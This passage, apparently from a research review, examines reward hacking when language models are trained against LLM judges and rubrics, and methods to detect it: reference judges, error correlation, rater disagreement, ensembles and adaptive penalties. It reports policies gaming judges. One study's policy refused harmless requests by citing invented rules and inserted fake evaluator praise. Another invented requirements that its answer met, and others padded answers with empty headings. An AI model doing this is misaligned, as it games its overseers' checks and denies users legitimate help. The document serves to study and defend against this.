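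A broader test of appropriateness covered matters such as relevance and repetition. Training on the sum lowered scores on this test by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The paper doesn't explain the gain in writing. Stories and essays may give a policy fewer easy points. Naming a checklist item without developing it earned no detectable reward in writing, which fits this explanation, but the same was true in science, where appropriateness still fell.

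### Why mistakes about the best answers matter most

A rubric can rank most answers correctly and still make a model's answers worse when used for training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that this happens mainly because of mistakes in scoring the best answers a policy can write. Like Shapira and colleagues in their work on sycophancy, they use an idealised version of training in which stronger training shifts more probability towards high-scoring answers.

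Suppose the untrained policy's answers are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, so their average quality is 0.5. An accurate judge gives each answer a score equal to its quality. A second judge ranks the worse half of the answers in reverse order but scores the better half correctly. A third does the opposite, giving the very best answer 0.5 and a middling one 1. The formula from Zhang and colleagues gives these average qualities after training:

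| Strength of training | Accurate judge | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The rubric's mistakes in ranking the worse half of the answers hardly matter, because training soon stops the policy from writing those answers. At a training strength of 10, the highest-scoring tenth of the original answers makes up 63% of what the policy writes, and the lowest-scoring half makes up less than 1%. When the rubric ranks the better half in reverse order, quality rises and then falls as training gets stronger, much like the over-optimisation curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

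The theory uses a simplified score that depends only on quality, so equally good answers always get the same score. It therefore doesn't cover judges that prefer the more padded of two equally good answers, a bias that a policy can also exploit.

Zhang and colleagues also found that rubrics are worse at separating strong answers than weak ones. They had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompts alone, then checked how often the rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's own overall preference between two answers. The scores matched on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The second figure is below 50% partly because the team counted ties as mismatches, so it doesn't mean that the worse answer usually scored higher. But a tie provides no training signal about which answer is better. In one case, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until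 the team added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them met.

This may help explain the medical results. Once two answers both contain the facts on the list, they differ mainly in their errors, padding and relevance. The rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues used rarely score these. The problem can also begin long before a policy nears full marks. Their final medical model still met fewer than half of the presence criteria by weight, but the theory is about how the judge ranks the best answers the policy can currently write, even if they are far from perfect.

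## Can a second judge, kept out of training, reveal gaming?

A policy learns the quirks of the judge that scores it during training. A second judge probably has some different quirks, so if the policy has gamed the training judge, its score from the second judge should rise less, or even fall. Mahmoud and colleagues used three reference judges to find criteria that the training judge had credited by mistake. The same comparison can also show when gaming begins during training.

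### Grading the same answers twice

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on medical questions in one run and science questions in another. Each question had its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. The reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which comes from a different developer and costs at least 20 times as much, too much to grade every answer during training. The check works like this:

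1. Every 20 training steps, the policy answers a fixed set of questions that it never trains on. The medical set has 1,000 questions from the hardest part of HealthBench, and the science set has 368 questions from a benchmark called ResearchQA.
2. The training judge grades each answer against the rubric for that question.
3. The reference judge grades the same answers against the same rubrics.
4. The researchers compare the two scores over time and look for a point where the training judge's score keeps rising but the reference judge's score starts to fall.

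In the medical run, both judges' scores rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen below that by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points.

The science run went wrong faster. The reference score peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell 21.5 points to about 46% by step 600. Smaller models showed the same pattern:

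| Model size | Medicine: peak reference score | Medicine: average over steps 400–600 | Science: peak reference score | Science: average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

Picking the best of about 30 measurements involves some luck, which matters more for the medical declines of 3 to 5 points than for the science declines of 16 to 22 points. The team also trained each of these models only once per subject.

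The judges' disagreements were almost all in one direction. For the 8-billion-parameter model at step 600, the training judge credited 41.5% of the medical criteria when the reference judge did not, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%. In science, the figures were 43.4% and 0.1%. The training judge was clearly more lenient, but it could have been lenient from the start, without any gaming.

### Why a constant bias does not matter

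Each judge's score is the sum of true quality, bias and noise. If the noise averages out, subtracting one judge's score from the other's gives

gap = training judge's bias − reference judge's bias

True quality cancels because both judges grade the same answers. If both biases stay constant, so does the gap. Here is a made-up example:

| | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 40 | 50 | 45 |
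| Reference judge, always 5 points too harsh | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| Training judge, always 20 points too generous | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Training judge that the policy has gamed | 60 | 70 | 80 |

The harsh reference judge gives the wrong score at every step, but because its harshness is constant, its curve still peaks at step 200 and then falls by 5 points. The training judge's scores would also fall if its bias were constant, but by the last row its bias has grown from 20 points to 35, which hides the fall.

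For this reason, Yang and colleagues treat the two curves moving apart during training as evidence, rather than the size of the gap.

Even a widening gap between the judges' scores can be misleading if both scores move in the same direction. Suppose a training judge always wrongly credits half of the unmet criteria. If an accurate judge finds that answers meet 50% of the criteria, the training judge reports 75%. If the true figure falls to 40%, the training judge reports 70%. The gap widens from 25 points to 30 because there are more unmet criteria to credit by mistake, not because the policy has learned to exploit the judge. A fixed error rate of this kind can't make one score rise while the other falls, which is what happened in the medical run after step 240.

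*SeekJudge* (2026) describes AI agents that learned to operate computer applications. A language model judged whether they had completed each task, and a rule-based program checked the same attempts. One judge was harsh but fairly steady: its pass rate was 16.9 points below the program's at the start of training and 13.9 points below at the end. Another judge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points while the program's rose by only 5.1. The 25-point difference between those increases is worrying, and the first judge's harshness would not have prevented a developer from noticing it.

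### When the reference judge's errors change

The constant-bias argument fails if the reference judge's errors change as the policy changes. Suppose true quality stays at 50 throughout training, but answers get longer and the reference judge penalizes length. Its bias might go from −5 to −15, lowering the score it gives from 45 to 35, so the policy would seem to have become worse even though its quality hadn't changed. A reference judge that favors something the policy is learning could also hide a real decline.

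Length is a realistic concern in the science run because every answer late in training reached the maximum length. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two strong judges had already given opposite verdicts on a trained model's more complete science answers.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't rule out this kind of changing bias, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. A change in the reference judge's bias therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole decline.

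A judge's accuracy can change even if the judge doesn't, because the policy gives it different answers to grade. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a fall in this accuracy as its working definition of reward hacking. The experiment keeps the judge frozen and measures how well its verdicts match the correct ones as the policy trains. This directly measures what a developer wants to know, but it requires correct verdicts, which nobody has for a short story. A reference judge can replace them, but its accuracy can fall for the same reason.

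### Policies that deceived the reference judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where the reference judge's score rose for the wrong reason. Following the design that Gao and colleagues introduced, they used gpt-oss-120b as the reference, or "gold", judge and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges, then trained policies against those judges. The gold judge graded the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

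The team built two kinds of small judge. Non-reasoning judges gave a score straight away, while reasoning judges first wrote out their thinking, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's reasoning.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

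Policies trained with the larger reasoning judges (4 and 8 billion parameters) seemed much better. The gold judge's scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then quickly. Both the training and gold judges now gave high scores, so a developer who looked only at these scores would have concluded that the training had worked.

The researchers then inspected 100 answers from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found it consistently using one strategy. The policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. Its answers cited a rule against the task, made up to fit the request, and included text praising the refusal as if an evaluator had written it.

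This is gaming, because the user gets nothing useful. The gold judge's instructions already had rules against such tricks, and the team rewrote the instructions several times to target this one, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing subset, while Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, scored 85.2%. The first policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on them and 90.8% on creative writing. One of its tricks was to invent requirements that its own answer met and add them to the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as real and mark down the other answer for missing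 them.

Arena-Hard used different prompts, a different judge and a different scoring method, but did not expose the deception. However, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that a judge from another developer would not have.

### Agreement on fixed answers is a poor guide

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each small judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 test examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

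| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's later scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| Same, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without the gold judge's example | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

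The judge with the highest agreement still led to ordinary gaming that the gold judge could detect. Two judges with almost identical agreement, 86.0 and 85.9, led to opposite results. The test examples came from models that had not trained against these judges, so they probably contained few of the tricks that the policies later discovered, and a judge can grade such examples well while still being easy to fool.

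The gold judge influenced the policies' training only indirectly, through small judges that had learned to reason like it. This may explain why it missed the deception. The small judges may have picked up its weaknesses too, so a policy that learned to fool one of them could also fool the gold judge. In terms of the earlier formula, both biases would have grown together, keeping the gap small.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, also found that a judge's accuracy on fixed answers did not predict whether a policy would exploit the judge. They tested this on maths problems with known solutions.

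*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a related mismatch between judge accuracy and policy scores on open-ended medical and science questions. The study compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the training judge, ratings made the verdicts less accurate in all four settings tested, yet policies trained on them scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produce fewer ties, which gives GRPO more differences to learn from. However, the outside grader was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family as the training judge, so some of the gain could come from preferences the two models share.

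### How often judges make the same mistakes

A reference judge is only useful where its mistakes differ from those of the training judge. Researchers measure this by marking each judge right or wrong on every item in a test and calculating the correlation between the judges' errors. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors say nothing about the other's, and 1 means that both are wrong on exactly the same items. For a panel of k judges with an average correlation of r,

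effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. At this correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

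Stronger judges' mistakes aren't necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels of judges on the same 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test that marks one answer in each pair as better.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
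| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| All the open and commercial models above | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

A correlation of 0.56 is high enough to weaken a two-judge check considerably. Suppose the training judge and the reference judge are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the reference judge would miss 8% of the training judge's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56, it would miss

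0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60

or about 60% of them. This is only a rough guide to what happens in training, because the test used fixed answers and not answers from a policy that had learned to exploit a judge.

The correlation between the strongest judges may also be partly due to wrong labels in the test. If a test marks the wrong answer as better, every accurate judge will appear to make the same mistake. Judges that are right 92% of the time make few real errors, so a small number of wrong labels could account for a large share of their apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but this is a less demanding check because weaker judges make more real errors.

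It is unclear how much choosing a judge from another developer helps. On RewardBench, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading commercial models from different developers and 0.40 between Gemini models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Even so, the 21 configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

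In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, changing the prompt style or the random seed did little. Mixing strong and weak models helped more, since the correlation between a leading commercial model and a small open one was only 0.07. But the small models were wrong on about a third of the pairs, so while they may detect something that the stronger judges miss, they will also raise many false alarms.

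Developers can also fool themselves by counting every vote as separate evidence. In one example, ten judges compared two sets of answers on 100 prompts. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent made the difference statistically significant, but treating each prompt as one observation did not. When a reference panel finds an improvement, developers should therefore report how many prompts support it as well as how many votes.

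### Judges that favour familiar text

Judges also tend to favour text from their own model family. This is hard to measure because a family's answers may really be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, controlled for quality by comparing how different judges rated the same answers. They used four families of open models and 194 prompts, and no judge graded its own writing.

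The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support in head-to-head comparisons, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. The other judges' support was above half, which suggests that Qwen's answers were good. The 7.6-point difference is the extra support from Qwen's own family. Across the four model families, this extra support ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it persisted after the team adjusted for length, estimated quality and human preferences.

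Familiarity may explain part of the family preference. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, with each word fragment getting about twice the probability on average. Adjusting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%, although that doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference.

Rubrics reduce self-preference but don't remove it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared individual judges with a panel on HealthBench. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points too high out of 100, and a small Gemma model scored its own about 11 points too high. The Llama judges did not strongly favor their own family. These figures depend on the panel's verdicts, not on doctors' judgments. In a separate test with criteria that a program could check,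 a panel of five judges reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

If a reference judge always gave a policy 4 extra points for sounding familiar, the constant-bias argument would still hold. But training can change how familiar the policy sounds. Its score could rise as it adopts the phrasing of the judge's family, or fall as it moves away from that phrasing, with no change in quality. Pombal and colleagues also cite earlier work in which judges favoured models trained on text that those judges had generated. A policy can therefore be connected to a reference judge through its training data, even if the two have different names and developers.

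### Choosing a reference judge

Yang and colleagues' setup is a sensible starting point. The policy, training judge and reference judge came from three different model families, and the test questions were new to the policy. The correlation results suggest that this does not make the judges independent, but it avoids the most obvious connections.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests a stricter rule, under which the reference judge has no part in building the training judge. It should not supply the labels, reasoning or rubrics that the training judge learns from. Ideally, it should not have generated the policy's training data either, though developers who start from someone else's open model may be unable to check this.

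The reference judge also needs different instructions from the training judge, because two judges with the same rubric both miss what it leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues exposed such omissions using judgments made without a rubric. New instructions won't fix every weakness, though. Rewriting the gold judge's prompt did not stop it from accepting the needless refusals.

Even with these precautions, a split between the two scores is more informative than a rise in both. If the reference score falls while the training score rises, either the policy has become worse or the reference judge's errors have changed, and reading the answers can help decide which. If both scores rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found a weakness that both judges share. The correlations between current judges make the second explanation too likely to ignore.

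Someone therefore has to read samples when the scores look good as well as when they look bad. A sudden late rise in the reference score, like the one after step 700 in the experiment with reasoning judges, is a good reason to read more. In that experiment, a hundred answers were plenty because the policy used its trick so consistently. A trick as rare as the harmful encouragement that Williams and colleagues studied might not appear in a sample of that size.

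## What does disagreement between raters reveal?

A developer who suspects gaming can't read every answer a policy writes, so the answers raters disagree on are a natural place to start. Suppose one editor cares most about plot, another about style and a third about accuracy. If one story is clearly better than another, all three should prefer it, each for different reasons. But if a policy has only learned to imitate good style, the style editor may love its stories while the other two see no improvement.

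Raters also disagree about good work, so their disagreement can be a warning sign of metric gaming only if it is greater than usual.

### Measuring agreement

Counting how often two raters give the same mark is misleading, because raters who give nearly everything a 4 will often match by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For numerical ratings, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the set, whichever items they belong to. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement. At 0, ratings of the same item differ as much as ratings picked at random, and below 0 they differ more.

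Here is a made-up example with three readers and four stories:

| | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 | Alpha with reader A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | |
| Reader B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.82 |
| Reader C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −0.17 |

Readers A and B differ only on story 3, by one point, so their observed disagreement is 1/4, or 0.25. Their expected disagreement is 1.39, so alpha is 1 − 0.25/1.39, or 0.82. Reader C always gives 2 points less than reader A, so their observed disagreement is 4. Their expected disagreement is 3.43, so alpha is negative.

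Yet readers A and C rank the stories in the same order. The constant harshness of reader C's marks would not harm a policy trained on them. A low alpha can therefore come from a strict rater as well as from different opinions about which story is better.

### Psychiatrists with a shared rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote to invented messages about mental health. Their rubric described every point on a five-point scale for eight factors, and they practised using it together for 90 minutes before they began rating.

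Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.67. The highest here was 0.21, for active listening, and alpha was negative for four of the eight factors. By a related measure, only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between the replies.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous cases. Their ratings differed from the average by 0.60 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD.

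Alpha was lowest, at −0.20, for how clearly a reply stated the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this factor, and explained in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More broadly, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, one cared most about whether the person would seek help, and one emphasised cultural context.

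Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such differences. That conclusion seems too strong for the factor with the lowest alpha, since a rubric that stated whether a reminder was required would probably have removed much of the disagreement. The psychiatrists might still have argued about whether the rubric was right. With only three raters, the study can't show how common these positions are among psychiatrists.

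This case shows why growing agreement between raters isn't reassuring either. A policy could add the reminder to every reply, which would raise the strict psychiatrist's marks and barely change the others. The three raters would then agree more, whether or not the reminder helped anyone.

### Split votes on ordinary requests

Disagreement is also common on everyday questions. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two collections of paired answers, each pair rated by several people. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. These figures exclude pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference.

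The researchers read samples of the split pairs and sorted the causes into ten kinds. A pair could have several causes, and the four kinds missing from this table all concern refusals:

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
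| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Policies tend to exaggerate length and layout during training. When raters disagree about a long answer, the policy may have padded it, or some raters may just like detail.

Automatic judges don't reflect these splits. In MultiPref, an LLM judge picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed and 73.8% of the pairs where they didn't. Zhang and colleagues also estimated how often preference models would give a strongly split pair a smaller score gap than a pair on which people agreed. Guessing would give 50%, and ordinary preference models scored 40% to 49%. A policy can therefore earn a large reward for an answer that pleases only one side. New models that predicted both the average and the spread of people's opinions reached 58% to 65%, which is better but still weak.

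Votes on pairs contain too little information to show how divided readers are, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Suppose readers' scores for two stories average 2 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. In their model, the first story wins 76% of the time. If the averages and standard deviations all double, it still wins 76% of the time.

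Their solution is to collect a rough grade for each answer as well. Suppose a score above 0 counts as acceptable and a score above 2 as excellent. If 84% of readers find a story acceptable and 16% find it excellent, its scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. But in the experiments, preference models and LLM judges supplied the grades, so the estimated spread may partly reflect how those models grade.

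Even an accurate spread of ratings doesn't show why raters disagree. They may have different tastes, or they may be careless. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that every pair has one true preference and estimates how reliably each rater finds it. That assumption suits careless raters, but it could class the strict psychiatrist as unreliable for applying a consistent standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes checking each rater's consistency, for example over time or when the wording or order of the options changes. If raters keep giving the same answers and still disagree with each other, they probably have different tastes or standards.

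### Looking for a change

When raters disagree on a quarter or more of ordinary pairs, a single disagreement is very weak evidence of gaming. A rise in disagreement during training, or a cluster of disagreements around one feature, is a more useful sign.

Detecting a rise in disagreement requires the same raters to judge answers to the same prompts from several checkpoints, including the model before training. Figures from another model can't serve as the baseline, because disagreement can differ between models. When the psychiatrists rated how clearly replies set out an AI's limits, their average deviation was 0.92 for GPT-5's replies and 0.76 for Grok-4's.

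To find a cluster of disagreements, a developer can check whether raters split more often when an answer has a particular feature. If raters split on 30% of all story pairs, but on 60% of pairs where one story ends with a moral, the morals deserve a closer look. The raters may still just have different tastes in endings.

A drop in alpha can be a false alarm. Training often makes a policy's answers more alike, as when nearly every story became "galactic", and similar answers tend to get similar ratings, which lowers expected disagreement. If expected disagreement falls from 1.39 to 0.50 while observed disagreement stays at 0.25, alpha drops from 0.82 to 0.50 even though the raters differ no more than before. Developers should therefore track observed disagreement as well as alpha.

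### Penalising disagreement among preference models

Hiring people to rate every checkpoint is expensive, so researchers often measure disagreement among models instead. An ensemble is a group of preference models that all score the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores like this:

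reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

The number λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. With a large enough penalty, a policy gains little from an answer that only one of the five models rates highly. The team also tried using the lowest of the five scores as the reward.

Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger "gold" preference model as the truth, but in some runs they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons. They then used each method to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. They saw no over-optimisation with the penalty or the lowest score, but it still appeared with a simple average when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

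In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 preference models from five base models that differed only in their random seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary validation data. But as a summarising policy was trained against one of them, the preference models increasingly disagreed about how to rank its summaries, especially when the preference models came from different base models. A detector based on disagreement depends on this kind of increase.

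Ensembles usually gave better policies than single preference models, but every member still rewarded some of the same bad habits:

- About half of an assistant's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more of the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

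The last habit helps avoid factual errors but makes for poor summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policies had moved so far from the training examples that all the models made the same wrong prediction. Overall disagreement can therefore rise while the models still agree about a particular trick.

### Three judges and two bad summaries

In this made-up example, three judges score two summaries from 0 to 10. A careful reader would give each summary a 5. The first summary contains an invented quotation, which only judge 3 checks against the source. The second leaves out the article's main reservation, and no judge notices. The last column uses the formula from Coste and colleagues with λ = 0.5.

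| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Variance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Missing reservation | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The spread in the raters' scores makes the first trick visible, and the penalty cuts the reward from 7 to 3. For the second summary the spread is zero, so the penalty doesn't lower the reward and the policy learns to leave out reservations.

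*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can solve this problem. Three scores of 8 could come from accurate judges rating a summary worth 8, or from judges who each add 3 points to a summary worth 5. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the panel.

They also show how shared errors make a panel look better than it is. For J judges whose errors each have a variance of 1 and an average correlation of r,

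expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × (1 − r)

With four judges and independent errors, this comes to 0.75. If the correlation between their errors is 0.56, it falls to 0.33. The judges then agree more, even though they are equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges, roughly the number Afrin and Shihab measured. But Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another model's scores, and that model's mistakes would make the judges' errors look more alike than they are, so the true number could be somewhat higher.

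### Recent tests

Later experiments have confirmed that a panel can approve of the wrong thing. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on the average score of four evaluators. The average kept rising after the policy's accuracy on maths problems had started to fall.

Voting fails in the same way. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say that they didn't know. The untrained model correctly answered twelve of the training questions about the capitals of former states, but a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of those answers. On new questions, the two trained models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had named correctly before training. The vote failed because the judges had the same doubt, although the models learned to avoid good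 answers that the judges wrongly rejected rather than to produce bad ones that the judges wrongly rewarded.

Some tricks do make preference models disagree. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested eight preference models on pairs that set a sound answer against one with a deliberate flaw. When the flawed answer relied on fake or unsupported authority in law or policy, the worst model chose the sound answer 34% of the time and the best 98%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 64% of these pairs. That is close to a detection rate, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which two models to compare. The test also doesn't show how often those two disagree about answers without a planted flaw.

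Disagreement can also act as a filter during training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) had two LLM judges grade medical answers against rubrics. When the two differed by more than 30% of the scale, the training program gave the answer its group's average score, so GRPO neither reinforced nor discouraged it. This affected about 5% of answers and raised the policy's HealthBench score from 0.307 to 0.347. The best policy trained with a single judge scored 0.339.

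The gain depended heavily on the filter's threshold. On a subset of 1,000 questions, the score was 0.314 with no filter, 0.273 when the filter removed 2% of answers, 0.330 when it removed 5%, and 0.251 when it removed 14%. This uneven pattern suggests that luck in individual training runs explains some of the differences. The team also didn't check how many of the removed answers involved gaming. They warn that the filter could discard an answer in which one judge had correctly spotted a safety problem. When the goal is to detect gaming, a person should read such answers.

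A single model can also estimate its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes a preference model that gives a range instead of one score, and a wide range serves as a warning to the training program. Guarantees about such ranges normally assume that new answers resemble the ones used to set the ranges, but a policy's answers keep moving away from those during training. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to estimate uncertainty but deliberately leaves out policy training, so it can't show which would catch gaming.

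Judges asked directly about gaming can agree closely when they know what to look for. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had a Claude judge and a GPT judge decide whether AI agents had gamed them. The judges agreed on 87% to 98% of runs, depending on the agent, but they had planted shortcuts to look for, which a short story does not contain.

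### How much a split is worth

No published study seems to have measured how often a split among raters reveals gaming in a subjective task, or how often it wrongly flags a good answer. Invented figures can show how the two rates interact. Suppose a policy has gamed 100 of 1,000 answers, and the raters split on 60 of those. They also split on 270 of the other 900, or 30%, which is a normal rate for human raters. Of the 330 answers that split the raters, 60 would be gamed.

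| | Gamed | Not gamed | Share gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters split | 60 | 270 | 18% |
| Raters agreed | 40 | 630 | 6% |

A person who reads only the answers that split the raters will find gaming nearly twice as often as one who reads at random, where the rate is 10%, which usefully reduces the reading needed. But more than four out of five split answers are honest, and the raters agreed on 40 of the gamed ones. If the policy found a trick that nearly every rater liked, its gamed answers would split the raters less often than its honest ones, and reading only the split answers would find gaming less often than reading at random.

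## Do adversarial and changing rubrics expose gaming?

A trick that every rater likes won't split a panel, so finding it takes a deliberate search. Researchers have searched in four ways, under names that are easy to confuse:

- Someone reads the policy's answers, names a trick and writes a criterion against it.
- The training program withholds some of a rubric's criteria from the reward, so the policy can't count on them.
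- A second model, the critic, trains to find faults in the policy's answers.
- Researchers edit an answer and check whether the judge's score changes as it should.

Only the edits test the judge itself. The other methods are mainly for training a better policy, and what they reveal about gaming is a by-product.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues call their method Dynalize. It produced the list of bad storytelling habits described earlier, and it works like this:

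1. Every five training steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the 512 answers from the previous step, two for each of 16 prompts. It sees each answer's preference score, whether that score was above or below the group's average, and the penalties already in force.
2. It looks for a bad habit that the high-scoring answers share, and describes it so that a judge could spot it in a single answer. It may also report nothing.
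3. The program keeps the description only if GLM 5.2 found the habit under at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it. At most one penalty joins the list at a time.
4. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every new answer against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list once no sampled answer triggers it.

The reward is

reward = preference score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

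Suppose a patient mentions sleeping badly, and a counselling model's reply opens with "Okay, so" and asks two questions at once. The preference model scores it 1.4. Each habit carries a penalty of 0.5, so the reward is 1.4 − 0.5 × 2, or 0.4. A plainer reply scores 0.9 and incurs no penalty, so training favours it over the first reply, which would have won without the penalties.

By the Bradley–Terry formula, one penalty cancels the lead of a reply that the preference model predicts people will choose 62% of the time, and two penalties cancel the lead of a reply predicted to be chosen 73% of the time. A reply with a larger lead can break one or two rules and still score higher than the alternative.

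### The counselling experiment

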